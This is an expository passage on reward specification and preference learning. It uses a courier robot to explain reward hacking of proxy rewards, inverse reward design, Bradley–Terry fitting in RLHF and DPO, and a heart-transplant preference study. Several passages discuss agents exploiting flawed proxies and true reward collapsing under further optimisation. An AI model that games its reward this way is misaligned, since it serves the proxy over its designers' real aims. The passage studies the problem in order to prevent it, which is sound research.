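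In the 100-unit example, suppose the designer includes battery life in the reward but gives it half the correct weight. The robot then maximises $\sqrt{g} + 0.5\sqrt{b}$, splits the units 80 to 20, and achieves a true utility of 13.42. This recovers more than four-fifths of the loss from leaving battery life out. If the robot currently splits its units 90 to 10, for a true utility of 12.65, switching to the new reward improves the result. Skalse and colleagues would still call the reward hackable, because it ranks a 90–10 split above a 60–40 split, while the designer prefers the 60–40 split.

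The designer can use sensitivity analysis to find out how precise the weight on battery life has to be. Any weight from half to twice the correct one gives a utility of at least 13.42, so she could reasonably stop refining it. The shape of the reward may matter more. If the reward adds a fixed amount per unit of each attribute, such as $g + 0.9b$, the robot puts everything into gain and the utility is 10 again, as if she had left battery life out. However, sensitivity analysis can test only the attributes and shapes she thinks of trying.

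Limiting how far the agent optimises can help even with an attribute that nobody mentioned. Suppose the robot is rewarded for gain alone and starts with everything in battery life. If it stops anywhere between 25 and 75 units of gain, the designer's utility is at least 13.66. Marklund and colleagues prove a general version, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy combined with some limit on optimisation does better than the best uninformed policy, unless the policies are all certain to be equally good. In practice, developers limit optimisation by stopping training early or by penalising policies that move far from a starting policy.

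The law doesn't specify where the limit should be. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then suddenly collapsed, so good results so far are weak evidence that further training is safe. They also cite a study in which optimising deliberately flawed proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. A flawed proxy can evidently still work, but a designer needs an independent way to notice when it stops working.

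Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the designer update the proxy as the world changes, each time rewarding the attributes that give her the most utility per unit of resource. They prove that her utility keeps rising if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to respond. In the courier's case, she would reward gain until a unit of gain was worth no more than a unit of battery life, which happens at 50 units each. Another solution is for the robot to leave every unmentioned attribute as it found it. Any improvement in a correctly stated proxy is then a true improvement, but it is hard to build a robot that avoids affecting many things nobody has named.

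The robot can also treat the stated reward as evidence of what the designer wants instead of as a complete statement of it. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and co-workers proposed this approach, called inverse reward design, in 2017. Suppose the designer wrote her reward for gain with a flat town in mind, where every route drained the battery equally. She would have had no reason to mention the battery whether she cared about it or not, so her reward fits both $\sqrt{g}$ and $\sqrt{g} + \sqrt{b}$. In a hilly town, the best split depends on which of these is her utility function. A robot that considers them equally likely maximises their average, $\sqrt{g} + 0.5\sqrt{b}$, and chooses 80 to 20. This raises her utility from 10 to 13.42 if she cares about the battery and lowers it from 10 to 8.94 if she doesn't. The robot could avoid even that loss by asking her.

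Booth and colleagues see their results as support for this approach. In their study, 25 of the 30 rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. Because a reward that works in some environments can fail in others, the robot has reason to be less sure of it in unfamiliar places. But the robot can be unsure only about the utility functions it considers. If none of them includes the noise it makes outside a clinic, it will ignore that noise, even if it carefully weighs gain against battery use.

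## Can the function be learned from choices instead?

A designer who can't write down her utility function can often still say which of two runs she prefers. An engineer can fit a reward to many such choices and train the agent on it. This is called preference-based reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when developers use it to tune language models. The fitted reward is still a proxy, and an agent can exploit its errors. How closely it matches the designer's utility function depends on what she compares and on what the engineer assumes about her mistakes.

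### From choices to a reward

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe two steps: estimating a reward from the choices, then training a policy on that reward. For the courier, the engineer records some runs, shows the designer two at a time and notes which she picks. He then needs a formula that links her choices to rewards. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If runs $A$ and $B$ have total rewards $G(A)$ and $G(B)$, the probability that she picks $A$ is

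$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G(A) - G(B))}}.$$

Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, and a larger lead for $A$ brings it closer to 100.

To fit the reward, a computer looks for the numbers that make the designer's choices most probable. For each choice, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the run she picked. Suppose she picks $A$ over $B$ in 75 per cent of many comparisons. If the fitted totals are equal, the average loss is 0.69. If $A$ leads by 3, the average loss is 0.80, because the formula gives $A$ too high a probability and each choice of $B$ adds a large loss. The lowest possible average loss is 0.56, at a lead of $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, where the formula gives $A$ a probability of exactly 75 per cent.

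Designers rarely compare the same two runs many times, so the engineer fits the reward to all the pairs at once. If the reward is a weighted sum of euros, minutes and watt-hours, the computer adjusts the three weights until the total loss is as low as possible. For a language model, the "run" is a response to a prompt. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes a popular design in which a pretrained network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a small final part turns the list into a score.

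The agent then learns to maximise the fitted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips fitting a separate reward and trains the policy directly on the choices, but it relies on the same formula.

### What the formula assumes about mistakes

Dong and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula from a simple model of human error. A person has a utility for each option but perceives it with a random error, then picks whichever option seems better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the person's choices follow the formula exactly.

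An engineer can check two consequences of this assumption. Only the difference between two totals matters, so the designer must be equally reliable on every pair with the same difference, whether the runs are short and simple or long and confusing. The odds must also multiply, so if she picks $A$ over $B$ three times out of four, and $B$ over $C$ three times out of four, she must pick $A$ over $C$ nine times out of ten.

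A designer's choices don't reveal how careful she is. Doubling all her utilities and the size of her errors leaves the probability of each choice the same, so a careful person with mild preferences looks just like a careless one with strong preferences. This does no harm when one designer trains one robot, because the scale of the rewards doesn't affect the ranking of policies, but when an engineer combines several people's answers, the careful people will seem to have stronger preferences.

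In practice, datasets often contain only one choice for each pair, which gives the order of the two options but not how often one is chosen over the other. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that standard methods can still learn something about the strength of preferences, partly because neural networks give similar scores to similar responses. If a person prefers $A$ to $B$, and $C$ resembles $B$, the network will tend to score $A$ above $C$ too. The sizes of the learned differences therefore depend partly on which responses the network treats as similar.

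### The same choices from two different designers

Suppose one designer assigns three runs utilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, and another assigns them the squares of those values, 0, 0.25 and 0.81. Both rank the runs in the same order, so if neither makes mistakes, they will give the same answer to every comparison the engineer could ask for between runs whose outcomes are certain.

Each designer can now choose between the middle run for certain and a coin flip between the best and worst runs. The first designer values the sure run at 0.5 and the flip at 0.45, so she takes the sure run. The second values the sure run at 0.25 and the flip at 0.405, so she takes the flip. An engineer who has only seen comparisons of sure runs can't tell which designer he is working for, and half of the rewards he might write would lead to the wrong choice here.

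Errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula do distinguish the two designers. Suppose the formula, applied to four times their utilities, gives their error rates. The first designer then picks the worse run 12 per cent of the time when she compares the worst with the middle one, and 17 per cent of the time when she compares the middle with the best. The second designer makes these errors 27 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively. With enough repeated questions, the engineer could calculate the gaps between utilities from these error rates and predict each designer's attitude to the coin flip.

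But the engineer would then be inferring an attitude to risk from slips of attention. Perhaps the first designer errs in 27 per cent of comparisons between the worst and middle runs because failed deliveries look alike on a recording. The engineer would attribute the second designer's utilities to her and build a robot that gambles when she wouldn't. It seems much safer to ask her about gambles. For example, the engineer could describe two policies by how often each result occurs and let her choose.

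### How much remains open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain possible after unlimited data of various kinds. It calls a reward partially identifiable if the data leave more than one candidate. Its results for comparisons assume a known environment and a fixed discount factor, and apply only to transitions that can occur.

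| What the designer compares | What her choices leave open |
|---|---|
| Parts of runs, with Bradley–Terry errors | Nothing |
| Whole runs, with Bradley–Terry errors | Shaping that adds the same constant to every run's total |
| Lotteries over whole runs, without errors | The same shaping, and the scale of the rewards |
| Parts of runs, without errors | Always the scale, and in some environments everything except the order and sign of single-step rewards |

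A designer who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't. Skalse and colleagues explain that Bradley–Terry errors give information about the size of the differences between options, while perfect answers give only the order of the options. They add that this depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and wouldn't hold for many other kinds. Real people are unlikely to fit the assumed form exactly, so the top two rows are best read as upper limits.

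The third row is von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result stated in terms of rewards, so choices between lotteries determine everything about the function that the designer's preferences determine.

The last row varies because total reward is a sum. Without discounting, if the designer finds two small jobs exactly as good as one large job, the Markov reward for the large job must be twice that for a small one. So in some environments, comparisons of sure runs can determine more than the order of those runs. This assumes that her utility is the total reward itself. If her utility were the square root of the total, her ranking of sure runs would be the same, but the robot would be too willing to gamble.

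Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the engineer does with the reward. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to identify an optimal policy in the same environment, but error-free comparisons are not if the environment involves chance.

A reward learned from choices in one environment can be wrong in another. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers the reward from watching an expert drive rather than from comparisons. Suppose an icy street makes the robot slip half the time. A reward of −10 for slipping and 10 for getting through averages 0, and so does a reward of 0 for both, so the expert drives the same way under either. In a town where the robot slips only one time in ten, the first reward makes the street worth 8 on average, while the second still makes it worth 0. Comparisons of recorded runs avoid this problem because the designer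 sees whether the robot slipped, but they give no information about events that never occur in the recordings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly warns that RLHF can produce useful policies even though the data determine the reward only partly, and only for the kinds of comparison they cover.

Preference data for language models omits further information, because annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can always find the best available policy from the order of such responses alone. The proof uses two people who agree on the better response to every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter more. Suppose the courier robot can learn to be punctual in the clinic district or in the shopping district, but not in both. The designer prefers punctual runs in each district, and the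 robot can't learn from comparisons within a district which one she would give up. More data wouldn't help, since each comparison stays within one query. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) studies a learner with unlimited, error-free comparisons for every query, and even this learner couldn't determine which district she would give up.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* proposes asking people how much they would pay for the better response. If punctuality is worth 5 euros at the clinic and 1 euro at the shops, the robot should learn the clinic's streets. This works in theory, but prices are among the least stable answers people give. The designer could also provide the same information by comparing across districts.

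### Forty questions about heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) carried out the whole process, from collecting people's choices to training a policy. They applied it to the allocation of donor hearts, which the United States is reviewing. Earlier researchers typically asked people which patient should get an organ, or which patient attributes matter most. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that this confuses means with ends, so they asked what the system as a whole should achieve.

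Each question showed two hypothetical allocation systems, described by six results:

- the average years of life gained per donor heart
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive a year on the waiting list
- the share of patients who get a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from poor communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
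- the average distance a heart travels

In one example, the second system has 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list and gains 0.7 more years of life per heart, but performs 95 fewer transplants, including 55 fewer for patients from poor communities. Participants could choose either system or answer "too close to call".

The researchers assumed a linear utility function, $u(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, where each result $x_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and the six weights add up to 1. They justify this by proving that if utility can be any function that rises with each result, the number of questions needed can grow exponentially with the number of results. This is a worst-case result for maximizing two people's combined utility. It rules out completely free-form functions but doesn't show that the function has to be linear, since Keeney's multiplicative form also needs only a curve and a weight for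 each attribute.

Their algorithm for choosing questions has two phases. The first narrows the range of possible weights. Suppose there are only two attributes, and the courier's designer compares a run that scores 10 on gain and 2 on energy saving with one that scores 3 and 9. With a weight of $w$ on gain and $1-w$ on energy saving, the runs tie at $w = 0.5$. If she prefers the first run, her weight on gain must be above 0.5, which halves the range. The next question can split the remaining range at 0.75. With six attributes, each answer cuts the space of possible weights with a plane, and the algorithm places each cut through the middle of the remaining space.

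This works quickly at first but can stall, and nobody can say in advance how many questions it will need. After at most 30 questions, the algorithm moves to a second phase that has a guarantee. It keeps a long list of candidate profiles, each scaled so that the squares of its six values add up to 1. The profile a person likes best then has values in proportion to her weights, so finding that profile also finds her weights. For example, with two weights in the ratio 3 to 4, she would prefer the profile (0.6, 0.8) to every other.

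To find it, the algorithm takes a random sample from the list and asks her to sort it by choosing between pairs. It then uses her answers to rule out other profiles without asking about them. If her utility function is linear and she prefers $X$ to $Y$, the change from $X$ to $Y$ lowers her utility from any starting point, so the algorithm can discard any profile that would result from making that change to the current favourite. It repeats this until few enough candidates remain to compare directly.

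In simulations with six attributes, the combined algorithm needed fewer questions than either of its phases alone. A rival method needed about the same number as the combined algorithm, but the combined algorithm's estimates were 30 per cent more accurate when the simulated answers contained errors.

Of the real participants, 26 finished, after answering between 17 and 74 questions (39.8 on average). Another 22 gave up, typically early. The researchers recruited through academic communities, and 14 of the 26 who finished had doctorates, so the results show that the method works with persistent, well-educated people, but not what patients or the public want.

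Each participant then answered ten more random questions. The learned functions predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent excluding the "too close to call" answers. If predictions also count as correct when the function rated the rejected option no more than 0.1 above the chosen one, these figures rise to 91.2 and 93.6 per cent. Most of the errors therefore involved options with nearly equal ratings.

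The researchers also tested whether language models, which aren't restricted to a weighted sum, could do better. Thirteen participants had explained some of their choices in writing. The researchers gave three language models these explanations and the earlier answers, then had them predict the ten final answers.

| Predictor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear utility function | 82.3% |
| Language models with answers and explanations | 64.6–73.1% |
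| Language models that also saw the linear function | 72.3–79.2% |

Using the linear function for clear cases and a language model for close ones gave at most 77.7 per cent. The gap between the linear function and the best language model is only four answers out of 130, which is too small to conclude that the linear function is better. But written reasons added nothing to a function with six weights.

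### From the weights to a policy

On average, participants gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained and 0.28 to survival on the waiting list. The other four average weights were between 0.04 and 0.12. Participants disagreed a good deal, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in the weights on waiting-list survival, for example. Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the individual functions and trained an allocation policy to maximise the average.

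The researchers used a simulator with real records of donors and patients. A program that had information about the future calculated the best possible allocation for January to March 2019, and they trained a neural network to imitate it without that information. They then tested the network on April to December that year.

| Result | Current US policy | Most life years first | Trained policy | Best in hindsight |
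|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, poor communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Learned utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |

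The trained policy achieved 95 per cent of the best possible utility, compared with 66 per cent for the current policy, and did better than the current policy on everything except distance. However, giving each heart to the patient who would gain the most years achieved 92 per cent without any weights. That rule alone would have produced more than nine-tenths of the improvement over the current policy. The main benefit of the weights was to raise transplant rates for the two disadvantaged groups, which reduced the life years gained by about a tenth of a year per heart.

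Waiting-list survival had the second-largest weight but hardly varied between policies. A designer can save some effort by first checking which attributes her agent can influence.

### What the linear form leaves out

The second phase needs few questions because it assumes that someone who dislikes a change from one starting point will dislike it from any other. Many people's preferences don't fit this assumption. Someone might give up half a year of life per heart to raise the transplant rate in poor communities from 10 to 20 per cent, but not to raise it from 60 to 70. A linear function has to assign both increases the same value, and it can't express a minimum that every group should reach.

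Offering the same trade from two different starting points would test this directly. The 20 per cent of clear answers that the functions mispredicted could be ordinary mistakes or evidence of curved preferences. Asking some questions twice would help separate the two, since a person with curved preferences will tend to repeat an answer that the linear model mispredicts.

The choices also don't show how participants feel about risk. Each profile described results as if they were certain, so the square root of a participant's linear function fits her answers just as well. But the two functions would value a policy differently if it did very well in some years and badly in others. By maximising the average of the linear function, the researchers assumed that nobody minds such swings.

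### Learning several rewards from choices

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says that modelling preferences at best compresses many dimensions of reward into one number. Some researchers therefore try to learn a separate reward for each attribute.

In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025), the designer compares pairs of runs under given sets of weights. For example, the designer might have to say which run is better if gain counts for 70 per cent and energy saving for 30. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to the weighted sum of two unknown rewards, and answers under different weights allow the computer to separate them. A single policy takes the weights as an input, so a user can change the balance later without retraining. Mu and colleagues report that the method roughly matched an agent trained on the true rewards in standard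 tests, and outperformed it at managing an energy system and driving on a highway. The true rewards already define the goal exactly, so the learned ones presumably did better because they were easier to train on.

However, the designer has to judge runs under weights that aren't her own, and "70 per cent" has no clear meaning until someone sets the ranges of gain and energy saving. The method also relies on weighted sums, so it can miss a steady compromise between two extremes.

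Drago and colleagues ask the designer to compare two runs instead of asking for weights. The designer can answer that the first run is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Engineers commonly discard comparisons that people can't decide, but Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence of a conflict between attributes.

Their model gives each of the four answers a score, and the probability of an answer is $e$ to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all four. Let $\delta$ be the list of differences between the two runs, one for each of $d$ attributes. "First is better" scores half the sum of the differences, and "second is better" scores the negative of that. "Equally good" scores a fixed $\alpha$. "Incomparable" scores $\gamma\sqrt{d}\,\mathrm{std}(\delta) + \beta$, which grows as the differences spread apart.

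The courier runs that scored (10, 2) and (3, 9) differ by 7 on the first attribute and −7 on the second. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0$, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of about 98 per cent. If the first run were ahead by 7 on both attributes, "first is better" would have a probability of more than 99 per cent.

The fourth answer, "incomparable", makes fitting harder. With the fixed weights of the courier's ordinary reward, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so a computer that keeps moving downhill will reach the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that no sensible model that allows "incomparable" and has two or more attributes has a convex loss. When the designer answers "incomparable", the loss must be low if the differences between the runs are 7 and −7, and also if they are −7 and 7. Halfway between these, the runs are equal, so "incomparable"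 describes them poorly and the loss must be higher. A curve with a hump between two low points isn't convex, and a computer moving downhill can get stuck on the wrong side of the hump.

Even after a perfect fit, somebody still has to choose between the runs that the designer called incomparable.

### When pooled choices form a cycle

Developers of language models usually pool many people's choices and fit a single reward to them. Dong and colleagues give a small example that no single reward can fit. Across all annotators, two-thirds of choices favour the first response over the second, two-thirds the second over the third, and two-thirds the third over the first.

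Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a response chosen two-thirds of the time over another must have a reward that is higher by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The first response would therefore need a reward 0.69 higher than the second, the second 0.69 higher than the third, and the third 0.69 higher than the first. These differences add up to 2.08, but the differences around any cycle must add up to zero because each reward is added once and subtracted once. So no assignment of one reward to each response can fit the choices exactly. The best fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split in every comparison.

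Nobody in such a group needs to have strange preferences. Suppose the courier's customers form three equal groups, and each group has a clear order of preference between delivery times:

- morning, then afternoon, then evening
- afternoon, then evening, then morning
- evening, then morning, then afternoon

Two groups prefer morning to afternoon, two prefer afternoon to evening, and two prefer evening to morning. Each customer has a valid utility function, and the cycle appears only when the engineer pools their choices.

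Adding up the customers' utilities avoids the cycle, because the totals can always be ranked. If each group assigns utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 to the three times, in its order of preference, every time totals 1.5. If the second group instead gives the evening 0.9, almost as much as the afternoon, the evening wins with 1.9. Error-free choices would be the same in both cases, so we couldn't tell from them which total is right. The heart-transplant study avoided cycles in this way by learning a function for each person and then averaging them.

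The sum still depends on how much each person's utilities count. Dividing each person's weights by their total, for example, is a decision about fairness that comparisons can't settle. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites Harsanyi's theorem as a reason for adding utilities in RLHF, but notes that the theorem concerns utilities over lotteries, while the paper's own utilities concern sure outcomes. If the utility scales came from comparisons of sure outcomes, the sum of the utilities may not have the meaning Harsanyi's argument requires.

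Dong and colleagues also show that a more detailed reward model can make cycles a bigger problem. A crude model gives some different responses the same score, which loses information but also hides disagreements. As the model distinguishes more responses, the error from lost information shrinks and the error from disagreements tends to grow. In experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot conversations, the total error was often lowest at a middling level of detail. The same trade-off applies to DPO. A crude model doesn't resolve the disagreements, though, and its error is lower partly because it doesn't represent them.

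### Choosing after seeing the results

Another approach leaves the utility function unspecified while the agent learns what is possible. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose keeping the rewards, which record what happened, separate from the utility function, which measures how much the user values it. The agent learns a set of policies, each best for a different utility function. The user then compares their results and picks a policy.

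Their example is a mining company that can carry on as usual or explore for a much larger deposit. If it explores, it may be unable to fulfil its contracts, in which case it would pay a known penalty and lose an unknown amount of reputation. The utility is the value of what it mines, minus the penalty and the harm to its reputation, $h$, if it breaks a contract. The managers can't quantify $h$, so the agent learns a policy for each of several values of $h$.

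An example with made-up numbers shows why this helps. Suppose normal operations earn 100 for certain. Exploring earns 200 or 50 with equal chances, and the poor result breaks a contract, which brings a penalty of 20 and further harm $h$. Exploring is then worth $0.5 \times 200 + 0.5 \times (50 - 20 - h)$, or $115 - h/2$, which is more than 100 as long as $h$ is below 30. The managers only have to decide whether the harm would be more or less than 30, or simply which plan they prefer, so they don't need to estimate $h$.

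The same method works for other numbers that engineers usually fix in advance. Vamplew and colleagues suggest training policies for several levels of conditional value at risk, or for several discount factors. A designer who doesn't know whether her discount factor should be 0.99 or 0.995 may find it easy to choose between a robot that takes short jobs and one that waits for better-paid ones. If her needs change, she can switch to another of the trained policies without retraining.

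Training policies for many utility functions takes less work if a single network takes the details of the function as an input, and experience gathered under one function can improve the policies for the others. But if a utility function is nonlinear, the engineer may still have to include a running total in the state and choose whether to apply the function to single runs or to averages. Intermediate rewards that are harmless in ordinary training can change which policy is best when a nonlinear function is applied to the total, so the engineer may have to track them separately.

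The number of policies can become a more serious problem than the computing. With three attributes and weights in steps of 0.1, there are 66 sets of weights. With six attributes, as in the heart-transplant study, there are 3,003, and adding five levels of risk aversion makes 15,015. Many of these will lead to the same policy, but a designer can't carefully inspect even a few hundred. Someone has to choose which ones to show her, or she has to search by comparing policies two at a time. If she compares them, she is answering questions again, but now about results her robot can achieve.

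She can also judge only what the display contains. If a policy causes an accident once in 10,000 runs, a sample of 100 runs has about a 1 per cent chance of including one, so the policy will usually look as safe as the alternatives. To judge rare accidents, she needs an estimate of their probability and a considered view of how bad they would be.

A chosen policy is also tied to conditions in the town where the robot learned it. If a bridge closes or electricity prices double, the designer has to look at a new set of results and choose again. Zilberstein and colleagues give this as a reason for learning a utility function, which can be applied to policies that become possible later. The courier's designer might learn a function from her choices and then look at several policies that score well before deploying one.
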